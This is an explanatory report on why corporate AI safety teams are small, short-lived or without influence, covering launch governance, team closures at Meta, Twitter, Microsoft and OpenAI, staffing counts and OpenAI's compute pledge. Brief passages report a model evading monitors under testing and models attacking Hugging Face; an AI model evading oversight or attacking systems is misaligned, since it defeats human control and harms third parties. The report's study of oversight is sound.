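# Why corporate AI safety teams are often small, short-lived or without influence

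## What corporate AI safety teams do and what it means for one to last

An AI safety team is a group inside a company whose main task is to find, study or reduce harms from the company's own AI systems. Technology companies began setting up such teams in the late 2010s, at first mostly to deal with biased or intrusive products. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, later added teams that work on risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Many of these teams have been small or short-lived. Companies have dissolved some, moved the staff of others to different departments, and kept others but overruled them.

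Over the same years, written safety rules have multiplied. In 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. So a company can have an elaborate safety procedure on paper while its safety team is shrinking or gone.

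### Kinds of team

"Safety" covers at least five different jobs, and someone hired for one of them often could not do another.

Responsible AI teams deal with fairness, transparency, privacy and social harm in products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who did this work or had done it within the previous three years. They mostly added steps to the release process, wrote documentation and built software tools that other engineers could reuse. Product teams could often decline to use what they produced. The interviewees had little authority over products, and they made the most progress when they could present a concern as one of legal compliance or product quality.

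Alignment research is further from the product. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) defines its aim as making AI programs share the goals of the people who use them. Researchers work on this by changing how models learn. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists some of the work: better reward models (the automated graders that score a model's behaviour during training), training for honesty, and closing loopholes that let a model earn a high score without doing the task. The research produces training methods, tests and papers for the colleagues who train the next model, who can choose whether to use them.

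A dangerous-capability evaluation team tests whether a model could give serious help with, say, a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. To find out how much help a determined attacker could extract, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses. They report the results to the executives who decide whether to launch the model.

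Product safety and abuse prevention teams assume that people will misuse whatever the company sells. A 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) has four layers: controls on who can access what, classifiers (smaller models that screen prompts and answers in real time), slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). These teams produce software and enforcement decisions that the product depends on every day.

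Some companies also have small groups that advise on policy or on the company's mission. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) lists OpenAI's "AGI readiness" team, which was concerned with artificial general intelligence, among the safety structures the company has taken apart. Such groups write memos and recommendations for executives, boards and sometimes governments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises to draft recommendations on detecting novel biological threats early and to share them with policymakers. This work is useful, but a launch can usually go ahead without it.

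### From training run to launch

OpenAI's published rules give a fairly complete account of how the company releases a frontier model and what safety staff can do at each step.

Checks begin during training. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has run a monitoring system over training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The system examines a model's actions and its available written reasoning. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Working-level staff therefore have real power to stop a run, but the run can restart later.

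Every model that the framework covers then goes through automated tests before deployment, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens up a new kind of route. The panel can also ask for more evidence from a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or attacks on the model by outside experts. Meeting such a request takes time, so the panel can in effect delay deployment.

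If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. The report describes how the harm could occur, which protections are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The panel can then recommend launch, ask for more tests of the protections, or judge the protections insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

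Safety staff advise on the most important step, the decision to launch. The chief executive or a designee makes that decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the panel's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. It can also decide without the panel, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the framework, the board can also reverse a decision outright. The directors can therefore block a release, but they depend largely on what the executives report to them.

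The work continues after launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, commits it to recording why it judged the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement would no longer hold. Abuse-prevention staff watch for those conditions, among other things, and response teams investigate incidents.

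OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all of this in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. By August 18, it had disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training, prompted by the Astra results and a security incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Before launch, OpenAI said a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions first.

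Astra came out on September 3. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the new precautions included a "blocking" alignment evaluation before the company used such models internally, a stronger check than any that safety staff hold over the public launch. Evaluators found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it was better at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI published that finding and released the model, accepting the remaining risk.

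Anthropic makes the decision differently. Its experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision together. This gives one safety official a formal say, although Anthropic has no rule for when the two disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems make the world risky anyway.

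Google has published much less on this point. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. A GovAI researcher complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that outsiders can't tell from this who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The complaint is fair, because a governance function could be a safety team with a veto or a committee of product executives.

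### Size, survival and influence

People who say that a safety team has "failed" or "been gutted" may mean quite different things, and the evidence for each is different.

The simplest measure is size, which covers the number of staff and the computing power and money the team controls. Size is mainly useful when compared with that of the whole company, since a team of ten is large in a company of a hundred people but not in one of five thousand.

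A corporate AI safety team can survive in two senses. Unit survival means the team still exists, with a head, members and a task of its own. Function survival means somebody in the company still does the work. A company can disband the unit while other employees carry on its function. The reverse also happens, when a team keeps its name but its members work on something else.

Influence is the degree to which a team's findings change what the company builds, when it releases it, or with what safeguards. It is easy to confuse with activity. Ahlawat and colleagues asked separately whether responsible AI staff could get their practices adopted and whether those practices then changed products. Staff often got their practices adopted, but the effect on products lagged well behind, a gap that organisational researchers call decoupling.

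A safety team can end even when all its members stay at the company. Suppose a company has a ten-person team that tests every new model for biological and cyber misuse. The team writes a joint report, which its head presents to the executives before each launch. The company then splits the team among four departments, sending four people to model training, three to security, two to product and one to policy.

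The head's place at the launch meeting disappears immediately, as does the joint report unless someone takes it over. Nobody's job now includes looking at the biological and cyber results together. Less visibly, when a deadline approaches, four managers decide separately whether the tests can wait, and none of them has safety as a main task.

But much may remain. All ten people still have jobs, and the test software still runs. The four in model training could gain influence, because they might catch a problem months earlier than before and fix it themselves instead of writing it up.

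Now suppose that a year passes. Two of the ten have left, and their departments have filled the vacancies with ordinary engineers. Three more spend most of their time on product features. The company can still announce, truthfully, that it laid nobody off and that safety work continues across the organisation. Unit survival is zero, and half of the original staff still do the original work. Whether the function has survived depends on things that no announcement is likely to contain. An outsider would need to know:

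- whether the next model went through the same tests, at the same stage and with as much computing power;
- who writes the report now, and who reads it before a launch;
- who sets the priorities and decides the promotions of the five who remain;
- when a finding last changed a release.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, telling TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. TNW noted in a correction that nobody disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The dispute is therefore about whether the unit survived. The two accounts largely agree, at least on paper, on whether its function did, and neither establishes how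 much influence the new arrangement has. The slowdown over Astra that same month is little help in judging that influence, because OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

Several explanations could account for teams that are small, short-lived or without influence. Competition may make companies less willing to tolerate delays and the people who cause them. A team may rank too low in the organisation, or have too few decision rights, to win an argument with a product division. Launch dates and performance metrics may reward shipping products and achieving measurable results, whereas preventing a harm leaves no result to measure. Resignations and dismissals may remove a team's experts and the senior people who protected it. Companies may expand teams under public and legal pressure after a scandal, then let them shrink once attention moves on. The companies' own explanation, Axios reported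 in 2024, is that safety work does more good when spread through the whole company than when confined to a separate team, in which case closing that team need not be a loss.

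## What became of the teams, 2019 to 2026

From September 2022 to early 2026, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI closed at least seven AI safety teams between them. OpenAI may also have closed an eighth, Preparedness, though the company says that team still exists. The table also includes Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which survived a round of cuts. Lifetimes run from a team's founding until it closed or its members dispersed, so they don't show whether anyone continued the work. Where only the founding year is on record, the table gives the lifetime as a range of months.

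| Company | Team | Task | Founded | Ended or changed | Months | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | Spot harms in new products and features | 2018 | September 2022 | 44–56 | About 24 | Meta closed the team and reassigned most members |
| Twitter | Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Audit algorithms for bias and other harm | Early 2021 | November 2022 | About 20 | Not reported | Twitter laid off all but one member |
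| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | Help product teams apply the company's AI principles | 2020 or earlier | March 2023 | At least 26 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Microsoft moved most members, then closed the team |
| Meta | Responsible AI | Find bias and other problems in AI models | 2019 | November 2023 | 46–58 | Not reported | Meta dispersed members to other AI teams |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | Learn to control AI much smarter than people | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 10 | Not reported | OpenAI merged the work into its research teams |
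| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | Advise on preparing for artificial general intelligence | Not reported | October 2024 | Unknown | Not reported | OpenAI spread members among other teams |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 | 7 | OpenAI transferred all members |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from models | October 2023 | July 2026 (disputed) | About 33 | Not reported | The Financial Times reported a closure, which OpenAI denies |
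| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Write the company's AI rules and principles | 2019 | Running in March 2023 | At least 38, unfinished | Not reported | Survived the 2023 layoffs |

### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's team was called META, an acronym unrelated to the company that owns Facebook. Twitter built it in early 2021 around Rumman Chowdhury, whose start-up it had just bought. In Tech Brew's interview *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (June 2021), Chowdhury described regular meetings with some of the most senior people in the company and said the team was hiring aggressively. Its members were sorting Twitter's models into high, medium and low risk, and planned to test them alongside the engineers who ran them. That October, Twitter published research showing that its ranking system amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven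 countries studied. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised the company for publishing such results, but warned that teams like this are fragile because executives may quickly go from hiring for them to cutting their budgets.

Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022. Within about a week the company had laid off everyone on the team except one person, who quit before the end of November, according to Business Insider. Twitter gave no reason specific to the team. In an email to all staff, quoted by Gizmodo (2022), the company called the layoffs "necessary to ensure the company's success moving forward".

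Chowdhury thought the Twitter team's removal was partly political. In remarks that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) reproduced, Chowdhury complained that people mistook scientific work on ethics for a liberal agenda. Some evidence suggests that Musk had singled the team out. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that the members knew beforehand that Musk meant to get rid of them, and hurried to publish months of research before the sale. But Twitter was also preparing to cut about half of its 7,500 employees, so saving money would also explain much of what happened.

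Twitter had begun fixing its automatic photo-cropping tool, which treated people differently by race, before the team published its study of the bias. The tool's removal is one of the team's best-known successes, and Gizmodo credited the team's research with it. In Chowdhury's own account, senior managers had promised to fix the tool before Chowdhury arrived. Twitter then introduced a prototype without the old cropping, and the team followed with its public study, which may well have helped complete the change.

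Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers work out what the company's AI principles meant for particular products. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that Microsoft moved most of the members elsewhere in October 2022, leaving about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team in a recorded meeting that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but he said of the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving". On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members on a video call that it was closing the team.

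Microsoft's stated reason was that responsible AI work belonged inside the product and design teams. It told Fortune that "hundreds" of people worked on AI ethics across the company. Former members replied that product teams had often read the official principles without seeing how they applied, and that their own job had been to explain this.

In Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, Microsoft says the team it closed had fewer than ten people. That matches Platformer's count for early 2023, but the team was that small only because Microsoft had moved more than 20 people out of it five months earlier. Citing only the smaller number is misleading, but it would be just as misleading to say that Microsoft fired 30 ethicists, since most of the original team still worked at the company. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many of the people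 who moved were still working on ethics a year later.

Meta closed two teams in fourteen months. Responsible Innovation, which vice president Margaret Stewart set up in 2018, consulted users, academics and privacy specialists about possible harms from new products. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, connects its closure with a bad year for the company. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and Mark Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink. A Meta representative said that the company remained committed to the team's aims and would find new roles for most of its two dozen members, but didn't promise one to everybody. In March 2023, Meta told Fortune that most of them were still at the company and working directly with product teams.

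Meta's Responsible AI team had a longer and odder decline. Startup Daily's *Not responsible* dates the team to 2019 and says its work included checking whether Meta trained its models on sufficiently diverse data. In 2022, Meta broke up its central AI division so that AI teams would answer to product departments. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, the Responsible AI team went to Social Impact, a department that builds tools for nonprofit groups. That department was not central to Meta's AI business. In November 2023, Meta dispersed the team, sending most members to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. The company said it wanted the staff closer to the development of core products, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023).

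That explanation is reasonable, and generative AI was closer to the products than a department for nonprofits. But Meta had told Fortune eight months earlier that the 2022 reorganisation had already brought its responsible AI staff closer to product design. If that was true, it's unclear why they needed to move again. Maginative's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team* connects the second move with Meta's effort to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and notes that several of the team's former leaders had already left. The two accounts are compatible, since a company in a hurry to build generative AI would want more staff on it, including people who could make it safer.

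### OpenAI

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike. Both left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the separate team about ten months after creating it.

OpenAI told Axios that it had begun merging the team's work into its other research "weeks ago", before either Sutskever's or Leike's departure became public. People often treat the departures and the dissolution as a single event. Çıtak (2026), for example, writes in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that the dissolution followed the leaders' departure. Managers may have known that the two were leaving when the merging began. But if OpenAI's dates are right, it was already breaking up the team when they left, so their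 exit can't fully explain the team's end.

OpenAI said it disbanded the team to integrate its work more deeply with research. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had put too little computing power into the problem the team existed to solve. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Both men described the company's general attitude to safety, but neither explained why the work would go better without its own team, which is the part of the decision that needed defending.

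OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* credits the team with OpenAI's five-stage scheme for describing AI progress. Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for artificial general intelligence, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He expected to have more effect outside the industry, and OpenAI offered to support his independent work.

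Brundage's team was a small advisory group that had formed around him, and it may simply have ended because he left. Altman's critics, as reported by The Decoder, see only two possible explanations for closing such teams: either OpenAI no longer expects advanced AI soon, or it is being irresponsible. What Brundage told colleagues about the handover fits the explanation that the team ended with his departure. The team's economists had moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, the other members were going to various teams, and Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. However, a policy researcher who had worked on dangerous-capability evaluations and on the possible sentience of AI systems left soon afterwards, unable to see a place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

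OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024 with Joshua Achiam as its leader, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had transferred all seven of the team's employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine restructuring for a fast-growing company and said the employees would do similar work in their new roles.

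It is hard to say how serious a loss this was, because accounts of the team's job differ. Platformer says the team promoted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. Çıtak says OpenAI created it to explain the company's goals to the public and to its own staff, but also says it had the much larger aim of making sure that AI follows human intent when the stakes are high. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), a harsher account in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, calls the futurist title a nominal post and says Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch. That right would have made the team one of the more powerful safety groups in the industry. Neither Platformer nor Çıtak mentions it, and under OpenAI's published framework the Safety Advisory Group reviews frontier models before launch, so the more modest description of the team's job is probably closer to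 the truth.

The futurist post did not last either. In July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month, and OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him. OpenAI also folded its safety organisation into research that month (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It is unclear whether it disbanded Preparedness at the same time.

### Teams that lasted

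When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote principles and rules for the whole company. Ethics and Society had shown individual product teams how to follow those principles and rules, and had created rules where none existed.

Choosing in that order made business sense, because a large company needs one place that sets the rules but can at least hope that product teams will learn to apply them without help. But the choice also risked decoupling, because Microsoft kept the rules without the team that had connected them to products. Microsoft would dispute that, as it said it had increased the number of people working on its AI principles over six years, both in the Office and in product teams.

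Among the frontier AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem the most likely to have long-lived safety teams. Google DeepMind has employed researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence for years, and Anthropic has done alignment research since its early days. Under their 2026 safety policies, both companies need staff to do a good deal of evaluation. Anthropic, for instance, needs people to write and review its regular Risk Reports.

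This is decent evidence that the safety function survives at both companies, but weaker evidence that the same teams do. A company can meet a reporting duty with a team that has kept the same head and budget for years, or with people recently brought together from several departments. Calculating how long these groups have lasted would require knowing when each began and whether it has run without a break. Journalists reported those dates for Superalignment and Mission Alignment because the teams had closed, but they rarely do so for teams that are still running.

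Google's case shows how little outsiders can determine from public statements. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that the company had cut some responsible AI jobs. Google called the claims inaccurate and told Fortune that it was continuing to invest in these teams. It could have cut some jobs while adding others, and neither side gave numbers.

### How long a team lasts

The typical closed team lasted two to three years. The table gives seven lifetimes, leaving out AGI Readiness, which has no known founding date, and Microsoft's surviving Office. They are about 10, 16 and 20 months, at least 26 for Ethics and Society, about 33 for Preparedness, and more than three and a half years for each of Meta's two teams. The median is at least 26 months and at most about 33, which it would reach if Ethics and Society outlived Preparedness. OpenAI says Preparedness still exists, and leaving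 it out puts the median between 23 and 38 months.

Most teams are in the table because they closed, so the table doesn't show that a typical safety team lasts two to three years. Even Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is included only because reporters mentioned it while covering the closure of the Ethics and Society team.

The error can be large. Suppose companies start nine teams on the same day. Four close, after 12, 20, 28 and 36 months, and the other five are still running after six years. A newspaper reader who sees accurate reports of only the four closures would calculate an average lifetime of two years. But the median lifetime of all nine teams is at least six years, because more than half of them are still running.

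Statisticians have a standard way of handling unfinished lifetimes, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each closure one takes the share of the teams still running just beforehand that survived it, and then multiplies these shares together. For the nine teams this gives

8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/9,

so about 56% of teams survive beyond three years. The method uses the running teams properly, because each counts as a survivor for as long as anyone has observed it. But it needs a list of all the teams that companies founded, including the ones that never made the news, and companies don't publish such a list.

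The median of the seven lifetimes is a bit over two years, but a few missing teams could change it considerably. If Microsoft's Office, Google DeepMind's safety researchers and Anthropic's alignment researchers have each run without interruption for more than five years, adding them would raise the median to more than three years. The median therefore isn't a good basis for predicting how long the next team will last.

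The number of closures depends on whether one counts teams or the work they did. Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to Mission Alignment, so the two could be counted as separate teams that closed one after the other, or as one line of work that changed its name in 2024 and continued until 2026. TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, counting Superalignment and AGI Readiness but leaving out Mission Alignment, which would have made four.

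Some of these problems make lifetimes look too long. Ethics and Society formally existed until March 2023, but it had lost about three quarters of its people the previous October, and the remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans. Meta's Responsible AI team could reasonably be counted as having ended, or at least changed, when it moved to Social Impact in 2022. Other closures were barely reported. Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service, in March 2023, and Fortune's article covered the layoffs in one sentence, without the unit's founding date or headcount.

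Selective reporting casts more doubt on the average than on the individual histories. Even if many teams elsewhere survived without attracting coverage, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with the long-term consequences of AI in under two years, and perhaps a fourth a few months later. One of the three had a task that OpenAI expected to take four years.

### Reorganisations of other teams

Two or three years might be a normal lifetime for any team at a technology company. We can't tell, because companies with safety teams don't publish how often they close or reorganize their other teams. We have only examples, which suggest that much of the upheaval has nothing to do with safety.

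Meta is the clearest case. Its 2022 reorganisation broke up the whole central AI division, which included the Responsible AI team. The company rearranged its AI teams again in 2023 and in May 2025, when it split one large organisation into smaller groups. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that the aim both times was to develop products faster. After three reorganisations in roughly three years, Meta researchers working on advertising or augmented reality also had good reason to expect a new manager before long.

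Companies also closed teams that did other kinds of work. In November 2022, Meta laid off all 50 people in Probability, a machine-learning research group that worked on subjects such as chip design, recommendations and the efficiency of models, according to VentureBeat. The group was about twice the size of Responsible Innovation. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video app, in 2026 while it was concentrating on its main business. Information Age reported that companies across the industry had cut dozens of ethics jobs by March 2023, compared with tens of thousands of layoffs in total. That comparison is less useful because the number of ethics jobs before the cuts is unknown.

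Twitter laid off about half its staff. Gizmodo found about half a dozen members of the machine-learning ethics team who had lost their jobs, and one person stayed. If seven people each independently had a 50% chance of keeping their job, the chance that no more than one would stay is about 6%. This figure overstates how unusual the losses were, because companies tend to cut whole teams at once, and Twitter eliminated its human rights team on the same day. The report that the members knew of Musk's intentions in advance is better evidence that the team was singled out.

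Companies do seem less likely to replace a safety team than another kind of team after breaking it up. When Meta split up its generative AI organisation in 2025, it created new teams with their own leaders, and nobody lost a job. When it dispersed the Responsible AI team in 2023, most members also kept their jobs, but Meta announced no new team to take over the old one's task. OpenAI did the same with Superalignment. Probability, a team with no connection to safety, had no reported successor either, but this happened to nearly every safety team in the table.

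## How small the teams are in staff, computing power and published research

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) estimates that about one in thirty employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety in March 2026. Mentat's commentary on the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the underlying numbers as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%. Olson calls this a rough estimate. According to Mentat, the column doesn't disclose the counting method or define a safety role, which makes the count hard for others to check.

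The average combines companies with very different numbers of safety staff. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. A single resignation at xAI could have removed a third or half of its safety team.

### Who counts as safety staff

OpenAI's figure has some support. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, described its safety groups during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a report from the trial, lists them: staff who build guardrails and run evaluations, the Preparedness team, alignment researchers, the people who write rules for the models' behaviour, and investigators. Kolter and Olson may both have relied on a number from inside OpenAI, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Both counts also date from before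 OpenAI reorganised its safety staff that summer.

Kolter's 200 people do most kinds of safety work, and only some of them study the long-term dangers that Superalignment worked on. A month before the testimony, the New Yorker had asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. According to Tech Brew, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply doesn't prove much, since OpenAI did have an alignment team.

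Counts of researchers alone are much lower. An independent tally from September 2025 put about 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of roughly 600 worldwide. Its compiler estimated these numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and included only teams that worked on safety full-time. Some readers who worked in the field thought the tally was too low. But even three times as many researchers at OpenAI would be less than a quarter of Kolter's 200.

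Even staff at Google DeepMind have trouble saying who counts as part of its safety teams. One of them said in 2024 that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible for the company's alignment and frontier safety teams. Though small, those teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

It has since become harder to say who counts as safety staff. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk. Two years earlier that team did much of the work behind the company's safety framework, and now "a huge number of teams across Google" share that work. Counting only the central team would miss most of these people, but many of them spend most of the week on something else.

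### Choosing a denominator

Suppose an AI company has 4,500 employees, about as many as OpenAI had in July 2026, according to The Information. The other numbers in this example are made up. The company has 2,000 technical staff, including 600 researchers. It employs 200 people full-time on safety, of whom 150 are technical staff, including 60 researchers. Another 400 technical staff, including 160 researchers, each spend a quarter of their time on safety, which adds up to 100 full-time jobs, 40 of them in research.

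| Compared with | Full-time safety staff only | Part-time work added by hours | Everyone who does any safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,500 staff | 200 (4.4%) | 300 (6.7%) | 600 (13.3%) |
| 2,000 technical staff | 150 (7.5%) | 250 (12.5%) | 550 (27.5%) |
| 600 researchers | 60 (10%) | 100 (16.7%) | 220 (36.7%) |

The share ranges from 4.4% to almost 37% for the same workforce, depending on who is counted. Mixing the rows can mislead even more. A critic could divide the 60 safety researchers by all 4,500 employees and get 1.3%, while a press officer could compare the 200 safety staff with the 600 researchers and announce one safety employee for every three researchers.

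The 16.7% figure is the most useful for judging how a company divides its research between making models safer and making them more capable, because it compares researchers with researchers and counts part-time work by the hours it takes. Olson's 3.4% corresponds to the 4.4% in the top left. Both are reasonable measures of how much of its workforce a company gives to safety, but they also depend on how many salespeople the company employs.

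The companies are hiring a lot of salespeople. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that in a year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If the imaginary company hired 1,500 salespeople and nobody else, the share of its staff working full-time on safety would fall from 4.4% to 3.3% without any change in its research. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI, which, according to Mentat, was planning in March 2026 to nearly double its headcount within the year.

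OpenAI was also advertising for safety staff. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an analysis of job advertisements from May 2026, counted 58 trust-and-safety roles at OpenAI and 195 in sales and related work. The sales roles were 29% of OpenAI's advertised roles, so trust and safety made up nearly 9%, about twice the share of safety staff in its existing workforce. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that AI labs were looking to strengthen their safety teams. OpenAI was offering a researcher on biological and chemical risks a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

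These advertisements are decent evidence that OpenAI wanted more safety staff, but they don't show how many it hired. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing can lead to ten hires or to none. "Trust and safety" is also a loose category, and at most internet companies it includes people who deal with fraud and abusive users.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Alignment researchers test their ideas by training and running models, so they need computing power as well as colleagues. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team.

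When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. This meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, excluding anything it bought later, though people often remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. It may not all have been meant for the new team, either. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but said that many other teams would contribute.

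Because the base was fixed in 2023, OpenAI's pledge became a much smaller share of its computing as the company grew. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's spending is about 7% of the next year's, 2% of the year after that and less than 1% of the third year's. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending is not quite the same as computing power secured, but a pledge tied to 2023 would shrink similarly by either measure.

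OpenAI apparently didn't keep even the narrow promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members at the end. They all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a far smaller allocation in the regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

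In December 2023, despite the shortage, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. But Leike complained publicly about the same shortage when he left. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker investigation later found that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

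One possible defense of OpenAI is that the four years weren't over. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure refers to the same base, the team was well behind the 5% schedule, which would have given it about 4% in its ten months, but roughly on time under the slowest schedule.

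This defence is weak because a team with four years to solve a problem can't do much with computing power that arrives mostly in the last year. If OpenAI did plan to deliver most of it late, it is also odd that managers kept refusing small requests early on. And OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year. It could still have kept its pledge by giving the remaining computing power to alignment researchers elsewhere in the company, since the pledge was for work on the problem and not only for the team, but it would need to publish figures to show that it did.

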